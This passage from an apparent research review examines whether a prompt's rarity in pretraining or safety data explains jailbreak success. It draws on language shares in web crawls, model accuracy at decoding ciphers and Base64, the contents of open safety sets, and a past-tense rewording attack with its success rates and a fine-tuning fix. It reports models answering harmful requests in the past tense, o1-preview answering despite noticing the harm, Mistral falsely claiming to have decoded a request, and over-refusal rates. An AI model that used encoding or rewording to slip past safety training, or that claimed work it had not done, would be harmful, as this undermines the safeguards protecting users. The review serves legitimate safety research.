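The shares in the table come from three sources. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of language models, lists the figures for English, German, Japanese and Chinese from the twelfth week of 2026. The Arabic figure comes from *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). The Gujarati and Amharic figures come from Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated report on a crawl from August 2026. No person checked that report, so those two figures are the least certain. The last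 column multiplies each share by 2.4 billion pages, about the size of the July 2025 crawl.

| Language | Share of pages (%) | Pages in a crawl of 2.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| English | 41.06 | 985 million |
| German | 5.98 | 144 million |
| Japanese | 5.72 | 137 million |
| Chinese (simplified) | 4.99 | 120 million |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 17 million |
| Gujarati | 0.0127 | 305,000 |
| Amharic | 0.0046 | 110,000 |

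A language's share of Common Crawl pages has little to do with its number of speakers. Arabic has about 4.1 percent of the world's speakers and 0.7 percent of the pages. Gujarati has around 65 million native speakers, roughly half as many people as speak German, but German has about 470 times as many pages. Researchers often call a language low-resource if it has less than 0.1 percent of Common Crawl, and Keenable counts 122 languages below that line. The label covers a wide range, since a language just under the line would have more than 20 times as many pages as Amharic.

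A language's share varies from one collection to another. English makes up 41 percent of pages in Common Crawl but only a little over 10 percent of Wikipedia articles, according to *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026). The 53 African languages on Wikipedia together make up less than 5 percent of its articles. Among African languages, Swahili, the most widely spoken indigenous one, ranks third on Wikipedia and fourth in FineWeb2, a large corpus of non-English web text. Russian alone makes up 13.3 percent of FineWeb2's documents.

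Language identifiers make many mistakes on web text. *CommonLID* (2026) tests eight popular identifiers on hand-labelled web pages in 109 languages and finds that performance is still poor for many of the languages. In one example from Common Crawl's blog post about the project, also titled *CommonLID* (2026), an identifier labelled an English newspaper citation full of Nigerian names as Dagbani, a language of Ghana. In another, a French list of hotel ratings was labelled as Maltese.

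Such errors distort the figures for rare languages the most. Suppose that a crawl of 2.4 billion pages contains 120,000 pages in some language, and that a language identifier mislabels one English page in 10,000 as that language. This would add about 98,000 English pages to the language's count, so nearly half of its apparent text would be English. Errors can also make counts too low. *M-GATE* warns that Common Crawl probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya.

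Published language shares leave out text inside a page that is mostly in another language. An English page about Yoruba proverbs may quote dozens of them, but it counts as English. Dictionaries, language courses and forums where people switch between languages create the same problem. Olmo 3's English-only filter, for example, removes pages in Yoruba but probably lets through many English pages with some Yoruba in them. The model's exposure to Yoruba is therefore very small, but unlikely to be zero.

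A published share of zero can also result from rounding. Keenable lists eight languages at 0.0000 percent, including Cherokee and Kashmiri. In a crawl of 2.4 billion pages, a language with fewer than about 1,200 pages would round to that figure.

### Counting encoded text

Encoded text is harder to count than text in a particular language because it has no fixed vocabulary. Searching for "Base64" finds pages that discuss the encoding, many of which contain no encoded text, and misses unlabelled encoded passages.

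Searching for an encoded word does not work well either. Base64 converts text in groups of three bytes, so a word's encoding depends on where the word starts within a group. The word "cat" becomes "Y2F0" on its own, "IGNhdA==" after one space and "ICBjYXQ=" after two. A researcher would have to search for three versions of every word, and short versions would turn up by chance inside unrelated data.

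A more reliable method is to scan the corpus for long runs of the characters that Base64 allows, then decode each run and check whether the result is readable. Decoding is necessary because people also use Base64 for images, passwords and program files. A model trained on a million encoded images may have learned little about reading English sentences in Base64. The most relevant count for an encoded request is therefore the number of encoded passages that decode to prose.

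None of the string-search tools can do this, since they look up fixed strings and cannot test whether a passage decodes. The count function of *What's In My Big Data?* is a better starting point because it goes through every document, and researchers can add their own detector to its open code.

Shift ciphers such as ROT13 are easier to count because a word's encoded form does not depend on its position. In ROT13, "the" always becomes "gur". Researchers can search a corpus for the encoded forms of common phrases and compare how often different shifts appear.

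### Misses, filters and duplicates

An exact count can be too low even for an ordinary phrase, because Infini-gram matches whole tokens and the tokenizer may split a word differently at the start of a line, after a bracket or in capitals. A search for "a" counts the separate word "a", not the letter inside other words. In *Counting Clues*, Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025) allowed for different token splits by searching for several versions of each medical term, with different spacing and capitalization.

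Searching by character removes the tokenizer problem, but a paraphrase, a spelling mistake or a changed name still breaks the match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this by renaming the variables in pieces of code and trying to trace them to their sources. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of seven tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, it fell 30 to 45 points behind another method on a score for how high the true source ranks. A person would recognize the renamed code immediately, and a model might well treat it as familiar too.

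For this reason, the exact count of a whole prompt is nearly useless. Almost any request of more than a sentence will have a count of zero, even if it is entirely ordinary. Xu and colleagues use a more gradual measure to check whether test questions have leaked into training data. They take every 50-character passage in a question, starting a new passage at each word, and calculate the share that occurs at least once in the corpus:

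η = (number of passages with a count above zero) / (number of passages).

They call a question clean if η is below 20 percent and dirty if it is 80 percent or more. The same calculation could measure how much of a prompt's wording is new, but it too would count a good paraphrase as new.

Counts from Common Crawl are usually too high, because the raw crawl contains far more text than the filtered corpus a model trains on. The size of the error varies by type of text, since a filter that selects well-written prose may remove encoded text and lists but keep news articles. The raw crawls also change over time. Common Crawl cut off pages at one mebibyte (about a million bytes) until March 2025, when it raised the limit to five. In infini-gram mini's records, the average text per page rose by about a quarter between the February and March crawls. The new limit may explain the rise, and if so, string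 counts from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

Anyone counting must also decide whether to include every copy of a duplicated text. Elazar and colleagues found that about 50 percent of documents in RedPajama and more than 60 percent in the Pile were duplicates. The Pile's creators deliberately repeated some sources. The study counted only documents with identical text, so including near-copies would raise these figures. In C4, a sequence of ten question marks occurs nine million times.

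If one template accounts for most of a phrase's occurrences, the count greatly overstates the variety of contexts in which the model trained on the phrase. That variety probably matters more for understanding a new request than the number of copies does. Researchers can count distinct documents instead of occurrences, or remove duplicates before counting. But if the developers left the copies in the training data, the raw count is still the right measure of exposure, because the model trained on them.

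### Estimates for closed models

When a model's pretraining data is secret, researchers count occurrences in open corpora and assume the results apply to that model. In *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), Jiacheng Liu, who led the work on infini-gram, says only that open datasets "give us some proxy" for the data of leading models.

A substitute corpus works best when it follows a published recipe for the model's training data. RedPajama follows the one Meta published for LLaMA, and Jia and colleagues use it to stand in for LLaMA's data, though as a reconstruction it doesn't contain exactly the same documents. It is a weaker guide to Llama 2, because Meta did not reveal that model's training data.

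Open corpora also differ from one another. "University of Washington" accounts for 2.3 times as large a share of RedPajama as of DCLM-baseline, although both consist largely of English web pages. The counts come from different tools, but this is unlikely to explain the lower share in DCLM-baseline, because the tool used there, infini-gram mini, is less strict about what precedes the phrase, which would tend to raise its count. A closed corpus could easily differ from an open one by as much. Open corpora can probably show that one phrase is a thousand times as common as another, but a twofold difference means little unless it appears in several corpora.

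Proxy corpora are much less useful for estimating how much of a language a model saw, because developers make very different choices about which languages to keep. Almost 6 percent of the pages in Common Crawl are in Japanese, but the filter for Olmo 3's web data was designed to remove them. Using Olmo 3's corpus as a proxy for a multilingual model's pretraining data would give wrong estimates for nearly every language except English.

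A tokenizer can provide more direct evidence about a closed model, because companies sometimes release the tokenizer while keeping the data secret. Most tokenizers are built with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text into a new token, and repeats this thousands of times. In English text, "t" and "h" will merge early. The finished tokenizer lists the merges in order, which reflects how frequent each pair was in the sample.

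In *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), Hayase and colleagues work backwards from this list to the mixture of languages and other material in the sample. Let αᵢ be the unknown share of category i, such as French or computer code, and let fᵢ(p) be the frequency of pair p in typical text of that category. At every step, the merged pair m must have been at least as frequent as any other pair p:

Σ αᵢ fᵢ(m) ≥ Σ αᵢ fᵢ(p).

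One such inequality rules out few possible mixtures, but the inequalities from thousands of merges rule out most of them. In tests on tokenizers with known training data, the method recovered the proportions with high precision. Hayase and colleagues then applied it to commercial tokenizers and estimated that 39 percent of the training data for GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, compared with 47 percent for Mistral NeMo's. For the tokenizers of GPT-3.5 and Claude, they estimated that about 60 percent of the data was code.

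These figures describe the tokenizer's training data, which may differ from the model's. Developers can train a tokenizer on a small sample with extra code or languages, so that it handles them efficiently, then pretrain the model on a different mixture. The estimate of 60 percent code suggests that some do, since code is only a small part of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Companies also reuse tokenizers. Hayase and colleagues found that Llama 3's tokenizer extends the one from GPT-3.5, so part of its merge list reflects OpenAI's choice of data rather than Meta's.

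The method also gives shares for broad categories, not counts of particular strings. It can support the claim that GPT-4o's developers prepared for many languages, since they would otherwise have had little reason to build such a tokenizer, but it cannot show how many pages of Yoruba the model trained on or whether its training data included any harmful requests in ROT13.

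## Whether frequency in the corpus predicts what a model understands

The mismatched-generalization argument holds only if exposure produces capability. Exposure is how much text of a given kind a model trained on, and capability is what the model can do with such text, measured with a harmless task. Ciphers are a better test of this link than languages, which differ in grammar, script and subject matter as well as in frequency. The same procedure undoes all 25 shift ciphers, one for each distance that the letters can move along the alphabet, and they differ mainly in how often people use them.

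### Counting and decoding shift ciphers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, estimated how often each shift is mentioned in C4, an open corpus of English web pages. They searched for phrases that refer to a cipher, such as "Caesar cipher", "rot13" and "the next letter in the alphabet". They checked the matches by hand, removed false ones such as pages about a gene called ROT2, and sorted the rest by shift, counting each document once. They also tried searching for enciphered words, but this produced too many accidental matches. For example, moving each letter of "stop" back one place gives "rsno", which matches the abbreviation for the Royal Scottish National Orchestra.

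Like a search for the word "Base64", this method counts documents that discuss a cipher without containing any enciphered text. McCoy and colleagues had to assume that the number of examples is roughly proportional to the number of mentions, and that C4 resembles OpenAI's secret training data.

ROT13 was the most common shift, because people use it on forums to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. It appeared about 60 times as often as a shift of 2 and more than 100 times as often as a shift of 12. The next most common shifts were 1, the obvious choice for an example, and 3, which Julius Caesar used.

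The team then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode 100 ordinary news sentences at every shift. Each prompt stated the shift and gave an example. GPT-3.5 decoded 21 percent of the ROT13 sentences and none at any other shift. GPT-4 decoded 82 percent at a shift of 1, 76 percent at 3 and about half at 13, but less than 3 percent at any other shift. Difficulty cannot explain this pattern, since anyone who can undo shifts of 1 and 3 can also undo a shift of 2, yet GPT-4 decoded only 2 percent of the sentences at that shift. GPT-4 could read ROT13 only some of the time, which may also explain why it got Wei and colleagues' harmless ROT13 question right but gave unclear responses to most of their harmful ones.

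Corpus counts separate common shifts from rare ones, but they do not rank the common ones correctly. ROT13 is the most frequent shift in C4, yet GPT-4 did only third best on it. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may contain a different mix of documents than C4 does, since ROT13 appears mostly on forums and the other two common shifts appear mostly in explanations of ciphers. The type of document could also matter directly, because an explanation often prints the plain and enciphered text side by side, while a forum post hides the answer. A model might therefore learn more from one explanation than from many forum posts. Another possibility is that small shifts are easier once a model has learned them.

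Alphabetical order appears in C4 about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80 percent of word lists correctly in the first order and 32 percent in the second. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82 and 80 percent, so reversing an order is not hard in itself. Pig Latin is a word game that moves the first consonants of a word to its end and adds a syllable. GPT-4 was better at writing common variants of it than rare ones, but frequency had no significant effect on how well it read them. Reading an unfamiliar form may need less exposure than writing it, which matters for attacks that also require an encoded reply.

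Accuracy also depends on how probable the decoded message is. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of ROT13 sentences when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but 13 percent when it was an improbable string of words. When a model cannot work out the letters, it tends to produce something likely. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a university professor as "To be or not to be". Small open models still behave this way. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) describes Mistral 7B responding to a harmful Base64 request with a statement that it had decoded the text, followed by the opening of *Hamlet* or a recipe for tomato sauce.

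### Exposure without capability

The 2024 version of the cipher study added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Llama 3 and Gemini scored near zero on every shift, including ROT13. Claude 3 could read some of the rare shifts, although its accuracy was still highest on ROT13. Two smaller models, OLMo and Llama 2, scored zero on most tasks in preliminary tests.

Some newer models also score poorly on ROT13. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that none of its models could decode the cipher, including a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. All of these models were trained on large amounts of web text, which almost certainly included some ROT13, so exposure alone is not enough for a model to learn the cipher. A weaker model may fail to learn from text that is sufficient for a stronger one.

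How often a cipher appears in the corpus can predict how well a model decodes it only when the model has partial success with ciphers, as GPT-4 did in 2023. A model that decodes none of them, or all of them perfectly, shows no effect of frequency.

### Reasoning step by step

GPT-4 decoded shift ciphers much better when it could write out its working. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested it on single seven-letter words at every shift. When asked for the answer alone, it scored zero at most shifts. It averaged 32 percent across the shifts when the prompt told it to decode one letter at a time, and it got some words right at shifts where it had previously scored zero.

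Frequency still mattered. Prabhakar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a correct answer. For a shift of k, the model was

log odds = b₀ + b₁ log p(input) + b₂ log p(answer) + b₃ f(k) + b₄ k + b₅ min(k, 26 − k),

where f(k) is the number of times the shift comes up in C4, from the earlier study, and p is the probability that GPT-2, an older model, gives to a piece of text. The last term is the shorter way round the alphabet, since moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one. Every factor except the probability of the input had a significant effect.

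ROT13 is the most informative case. Its shift of 13 places is the longest in either direction, so it should be the hardest, but accuracy rose sharply there. Shifts of 1 and 3 are both common and short, so nobody can tell which property explains why GPT-4 did well on them. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, which supports the idea that small shifts are easier and may explain GPT-4's odd ranking of the three common ciphers.

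GPT-4 also seemed to have a second way of finding the answer in ROT13. When the answer was a common word, GPT-4 made an error in its letter-by-letter working but still ended with the correct word in 55 of 100 trials. At a shift of 4, this happened in 34 trials. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that the model could partly recall ROT13 words directly and so correct its own working.

Two further tests examined how writing out the steps helped. GPT-4 was almost perfect at an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so it could do the arithmetic. But when it was told to think of each letter and write an asterisk instead, its accuracy fell to roughly what it had been without any written steps. A test that allows only a short answer can therefore make a model seem unable to read a cipher that it could decode by writing out the steps.

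OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, which further narrowed the gap between common and rare ciphers. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compared shifts of 13 (ROT13) and 12 on an early version, o1-preview. The model decoded both about equally well when the hidden sentence was ordinary, but it did better with ROT13 when the sentence was less probable. It also used far more reasoning tokens for the rarer shift, even where its accuracy was the same, so rarity mostly increases how much reasoning a model like this needs to read a prompt.

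### Other ciphers, and harmful text

Shift ciphers are too similar to one another to show whether frequency matters more than other differences between formats. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) compared nine ciphers and encodings on five models. Atbash reverses the alphabet, so A becomes Z. Bacon's cipher uses two symbols and writes each letter as a group of five. The prompts included an example of each method and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

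The table gives the scores on 78 harmless texts. Each score averages the share of exact answers with two measures of partial similarity, so even nonsense answers score about 0.05.

| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Mistral Large | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar (shift of 3) | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Morse code | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
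| Atbash | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Bacon | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Best of the other five | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

Maskey and colleagues conclude that models decode only the methods that occur in pretraining corpora, but they did not count how often any of the methods appear in a corpus. They state that Bacon's cipher is rare, which may well be true, but they also report that it increases the number of tokens in a text almost eightfold. Either its rarity or its length could explain why models fail to decode it. Length alone probably doesn't prevent decoding, because Morse code also uses several symbols per letter and Claude read it almost perfectly. A first step would be to search a corpus for the cipher's name, and a second would be to test models on a more compact way of writing the same code.

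The five other methods are even weaker evidence about frequency. They include AES and RSA, modern encryption methods that programmers discuss constantly, but no amount of reading about them enables anyone to decrypt a message without the key. The Vigenère cipher, another of the five, uses a keyword to change the shift from letter to letter. Introductions to cryptography usually cover it, but models do badly on it. According to a summary in *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026), success rates on the CipherBank benchmark were 60 to 80 percent for ROT13 and Atbash, but under 2 percent for most models on Vigenère.

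Results on Atbash also depend heavily on the model. Atbash is probably rarer than the Caesar cipher, and GPT-4o did far worse on it, but Claude did about equally well on both. In an earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025), the small reasoning model o4-mini did much better on Atbash than GPT-4o.

Maskey and colleagues also asked the models to decode harmful instructions, but not to obey them. They interpret lower scores on this text as a sign of refusal, but their figures suggest two different causes. In the next table, exact match is the share of texts that the model reproduced perfectly, and BLEU measures the overlap in words and phrases. The first figure in each cell is for harmless text and the second for harmful instructions.

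| Model and method | Exact match | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Caesar | 0.99 / 0.64 | 1.00 / 0.65 |
| Claude, Morse | 0.95 / 0.61 | 0.98 / 0.64 |
| Claude, Atbash | 0.90 / 0.58 | 0.98 / 0.89 |
| GPT-4o, Caesar | 0.90 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
| GPT-4o mini, Caesar | 0.58 / 0.30 | 0.83 / 0.75 |

With Caesar and Morse, Claude's two scores fell together. It either decoded a harmful instruction perfectly or produced almost none of it, as one would expect if it refused about a third of the time. For Claude with Atbash, and for both GPT models, exact matches fell but most of the words were still right. These look like decoding errors, perhaps because the harmful texts were harder to spell out. Claude thus seems to have refused less often in Atbash than in Caesar, although it could read both. The mismatched-generalization argument predicts this kind of gap, but the evidence comes from one model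 and 100 instructions per cipher.

Researchers also need to score decoded text carefully. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) measures decoding partly by overlap in content words, because a decoded request can match 90 percent of the original's characters and still lack the harmful part.

### Newer models

Leading models now read common encodings well, even without reasoning or tools. *Base64Bench* had them convert 1,700 texts, from ordinary words to random characters, both into and out of Base64. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9 percent of the conversions exactly right, and GPT-5, with reasoning set to the minimum, got 65.8 percent. Claude also decoded 58 percent of random strings about 130 characters long. No corpus contains those strings, so the model must have learned something close to the general procedure. The smallest models could handle common words but not random text, which suggests they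 had mostly memorized frequent pieces.

ROT13 has become easy for chatbots too. In April 2026 the programmer Al Sweigart sent a short message in ROT13 to several of them without saying what it was. Sweigart (2026) reports in *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* that OpenAI's Instant 5.2, a DeepSeek model and Gemini 3 Pro all decoded it. The test used a single message in the most common shift, so it doesn't show whether chatbots can decode rare ones.

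Models still struggle with ciphers that the prompt does not explain. *Rashid* (2026) enciphered text in several languages and asked GPT-5.1 to identify the language, work out the cipher and recover the original. The model's attempts were close to random, and it consistently guessed that Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French were English. In *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026), enciphering text in 127 languages cut the share of languages that Gemma 4 could name from 64 percent to zero. GPT-5.6 Luna still named 3 to 4 percent, all of them well-known European languages. These tasks hide both the language and the key, which makes them much harder than a rare shift applied to English, so the failures cannot be attributed to the cipher's rarity.

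Safety measures make the strongest models hard to test. An automatic filter paused Sweigart's chat with Claude Opus 4.6, although the message was only a request to call its writer Christopher. *Base64Bench* had to leave out three Claude models because they refused or set off filters too often. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can find working attacks on ciphers, could not include GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 for the same reason. The best model it tested, Claude Mythos 5, broke 85.7 percent of the ciphers in the first tier. Breaking a cipher is a different task from reading a message, but an agent that can break ciphers could presumably write a few lines of code to undo any shift, common or rare.

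The latest published comparison of common and rare shifts seems to be the one with o1-preview in 2024, so it is uncertain whether any gap remains in the models of late 2026. In 2023, GPT-4 could read three shifts and almost no others, but leading models that can reason or run code probably no longer show such a sharp gap. Frequency is likely to matter more for small models and for replies without reasoning. If so, a low corpus count is becoming weaker evidence that a model cannot read a prompt.

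### Transfer between languages

A model can also understand a language better than the amount of text in that language would suggest, because it draws on what it learned in other languages. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer. To answer a chemistry question in Welsh, a model needs enough Welsh to understand the question, but it may have learned the chemistry from English. This would help explain why GPT-4 did well on OpenAI's translated exam, since the web probably has little Welsh text on many of the 57 subjects. Related languages can help too. A model that knows Italian and French can probably guess a good deal of Romansh, and a count of Romansh text doesn't measure that.

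Olmo 3 is harder to interpret. Its web data was filtered to keep only English, but Neuwinger and colleagues still got some unsafe answers from it in other languages, so it must have understood some of the requests. Transfer may partly explain this, but so may non-English text that the filter missed. Even if only 0.1 percent of the pretraining mix were in other languages, that would be about 5.9 billion tokens. The result shows that a model can understand some requests in a language that makes up a very small share of its pretraining data, but it leaves open whether a model can understand a language that is absent from that data.

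GPT-4 failed to extend its skill from shifts of 1 and 3 to a shift of 2, which shows that transfer is not automatic. Transfer may work better between languages because they share names, borrowed words and subject matter, and because translations put the same content side by side. A rare shift turns every word into an unfamiliar string, and few web pages explain what those strings mean.

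## What it means for a prompt to be new to the safety data

Researchers can measure safety-data novelty by counting, as they do for pretraining novelty. For a unit u,

p_safe(u) = s(u) / M,

where M is the number of safety examples and s(u) is the number of them that contain u.

Open safety sets are small enough to check in full, so a count of zero there means the share is zero. If researchers have only a sample, the share could still be slightly above zero when the count is zero. If the true share is p, a random sample of n examples contains no instance of u with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This probability falls to 5 percent when np is about 3, so after a count of zero, researchers can be 95 percent confident that p is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a sample of 50,000 examples, the limit is 3/50,000, or 0.006 percent.

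Even such a small share can matter. If a company had 10 million safety examples, 0.006 percent would be 600 of them, and in an experiment described below, 394 examples changed how a model responded to a whole class of requests. The rule requires a random sample, so it does not apply to the first 50,000 rows of a file sorted by source. If the method for detecting u misses half of the instances, the limit doubles to 0.012 percent. The rule also does not apply when researchers search a public safety set in place of a company's secret one, because the public set is not a sample of the secret one.

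### Choosing a unit

A prompt that is completely new by one measure can be completely familiar by another. Suppose someone asks in Swahili how forgers copied banknotes in the 1990s. The table gives rough expectations of how new this prompt would be, by each measure, relative to WildGuardMix, an open and mostly English safety set described in *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024).

| Unit | What to count | Likely result |
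|---|---|---|
| Wording | Examples that share long word sequences with the prompt | None |
| Grammar | Questions in the past tense | Some, many of them harmless |
| Language | Examples in Swahili | Few or none |
| Format | Examples in ordinary, unencoded text | Nearly all |
| Topic | Examples about fraud and other illegal activities | About 2,300 |
| Harm in a given form | Harmful requests about forgery in Swahili | None |

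The last unit matters most to the mismatched-generalization argument. A language or a tense may appear only in examples that do not teach refusal, as with the Romansh data for Apertus. Training on such examples could even teach the model to treat that language or tense as a sign that a request is harmless. Researchers therefore need to count the examples that teach the model to refuse separately from those that teach it to answer.

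Wording is the easiest unit to count, and developers already count it to keep test questions out of training data. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) treated a test prompt as a match if eight-token sequences shared with a single training example covered more than half of the prompt's tokens. They also tried comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, but found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a prompt on a similar subject. Removing the matching training examples cut WildGuardMix by 1.1 percent. After this kind of cleaning, every test prompt is new in its wording, even if the safety data cover its topic and style thoroughly.

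### What open safety sets contain

WildGuardMix has 86,759 training items. Rao and colleagues built it to train a filter that recognizes harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. Other developers have since used its prompts to train chat models. The table counts items, so a prompt that appears with two responses counts twice.

| Source | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompts written by language models | 22,575 | 8,948 |
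| Disguised prompts written by language models | 20,267 | 20,089 |
| Prompts from real users | 944 | 944 |
| Prompts from older, human-written safety sets | 2,130 | 7,361 |

The other 3,501 items cover responses that are hard to classify, such as answers that begin with a warning. Language models wrote about 87 percent of the prompts, and real users wrote about 2 percent. To make the disguised prompts, Rao and colleagues collected tactics from real conversations and combined between two and seven of them in each prompt. Almost half of the set is disguised, which is evidence that safety data contain more than plain requests. The set covers topics unevenly. Social stereotypes and discrimination account for 6,343 of the model-written items, about four times as many as cyberattacks.

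Rao and colleagues classify the prompts by harm and by whether they are disguised, but give no counts by language or encoding. Other work indicates that the set is overwhelmingly English. Neuwinger and colleagues treat its prompts as English originals to translate, and *PolyGuard* (2025) describes machine-translating the set to train a safety filter for 17 languages. Fewer than 2,000 of the prompts come from real users, and some of those may be in other languages.

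Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 both combine prompts from WildGuardMix, WildJailbreak and CoCoNot. WildJailbreak also contains direct and disguised prompts. CoCoNot covers requests that a model should not simply carry out, including some that are merely incomplete or impossible to answer.

| Fine-tuning prompts | Tülu 3 | Olmo 3 Instruct (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 50,000 | 49,373 |
| WildJailbreak | 50,000 | 49,965 |
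| CoCoNot | 10,983 | 10,957 |
| Aya (multilingual, not a safety set) | 100,000 | 99,987 |
| All fine-tuning prompts | 939,344 | 2,152,112 |

Both projects have nearly as many multilingual prompts as safety prompts but categorize them separately. The multilingual prompts come from Aya, a collection of general instructions, and probably few of them call for a refusal. If so, the models train on about 100,000 examples of answering requests from Aya and almost no examples of refusing requests in languages other than English.

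Models can learn to refuse from data other than the labelled safety examples. When Lambert and colleagues left those examples out of the fine-tuning data for their 8-billion-parameter model, it still averaged 74.7 on six safety tests, down from 93.1. The model may have learned some caution from other fine-tuning data, such as GPT-4's replies to real users, or from pretraining. Searching only the safety sets could therefore miss relevant examples.

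Researchers can combine several units to find the least familiar prompts. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tests harmful-prompt detectors trained on WildGuardMix with 412 prompts that share few word pairs with the training set and use attack strategies said to be absent from it. The method under test did only modestly worse on these prompts than on the full test set. However, the supposedly absent strategies include fictional framing, which probably does occur among WildGuardMix's disguised prompts because it is common in real jailbreak attempts.

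### Harmful requests in the past tense

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether refusal extends to requests in the past tense, which is common in pretraining text. They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each one as a question about the past. They allowed up to 20 rewordings of each request and counted the request as successful if at least one rewording produced a response that GPT-4 judged unsafe. They repeated the experiment in the future tense. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded for seven of the ten models they tested.

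| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 83 | 42 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 56 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 25 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0 | 74 | 59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 27 | 11 |

Allowing twenty attempts raises any attack's measured success rate, but the first rewording alone succeeded on GPT-4o for 57 percent of requests. Repeating a request without rewording it rarely works. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, sent GPT-4o similar direct requests from JailbreakBench 100 times each and got at least one unsafe answer for only 3 percent of the requests. The choice of judge matters more. When Llama-3 70B judged the past-tense responses, under instructions that required specific harmful details, the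 attack's success rate on GPT-4o was 65 percent instead of 88 percent.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 of the requests, each paired with a short refusal, and kept the other 50 requests for testing. They mixed the refusals with different amounts of ordinary conversation and measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

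| Refusals in the fine-tuning data | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No extra fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

All four mixtures contained the same 394 refusals, but the refusals had less effect when they made up a smaller share of the data.

This experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation between gaps in safety data and failures to refuse. Requests that are rare in the safety data may also be unusual in other ways, and any of those differences could explain a correlation. Here the researchers started from one model and changed only its training data, so something in the added data must have caused the improvement. The experiment also avoids the circular reasoning of inferring a gap in the data because an attack succeeded.

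The fine-tuning result still does not prove that a lack of past-tense examples caused the original failure. Training on 394 present-tense refusals might also have reduced attack success by making the model more cautious in general, but the researchers did not test this. Over-refusal rose sharply in the three mixtures that nearly eliminated the attack, so general caution probably played a part. The 2 percent mixture is better evidence for an effect specific to the past tense, because attack success fell by 50 points while over-refusal rose by only three. But the harmless requests used to measure over-refusal were not questions about the past, so the results do not show how often the fine-tuned models would refuse an innocent question about history.

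Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the failure to past-tense requests being out-of-distribution for refusal training. Another explanation is that models have learned to treat questions about history as harmless. Many are, such as a historian's or novelist's question about how people once committed a crime. Rewriting a request in the past tense can also change its meaning. An instruction to write a dangerous post, for example, can become a question about how people used to write such posts. The attack worked less well on requests for a specific piece of writing, such as a poem glorifying a particular event, perhaps because these are harder to rephrase as questions about history.

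The weaker results for the future tense support this second explanation. If unfamiliar grammar were the only problem, the future tense should work about as well as the past, but on Claude 3.5 Sonnet it succeeded for 5 percent of requests, compared with 53 percent for the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that safety data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, which would make the results consistent with the novelty explanation. Their paper also prints the same rewriting instruction for both tenses. This is probably a copying error, because the results are so different, but it leaves the exact wording of the future-tense instruction unknown.

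Further support comes from successful attacks on o1-preview. According to summaries of its reasoning, the model often recognized that the request might be harmful but answered anyway because the question was about history. That looks more like a mistaken judgement than a failure to notice the harm. Safety data could teach a model to make this mistake. WildGuardMix, for example, has a category of harmless questions about historical events, including one about the motives for the attacks of September 11, 2001. If OpenAI's data had a similar category but few harmful questions about the past, both explanations would be partly right. The model would have learned that questions about history are safe without seeing enough harmful ones to learn the exceptions.

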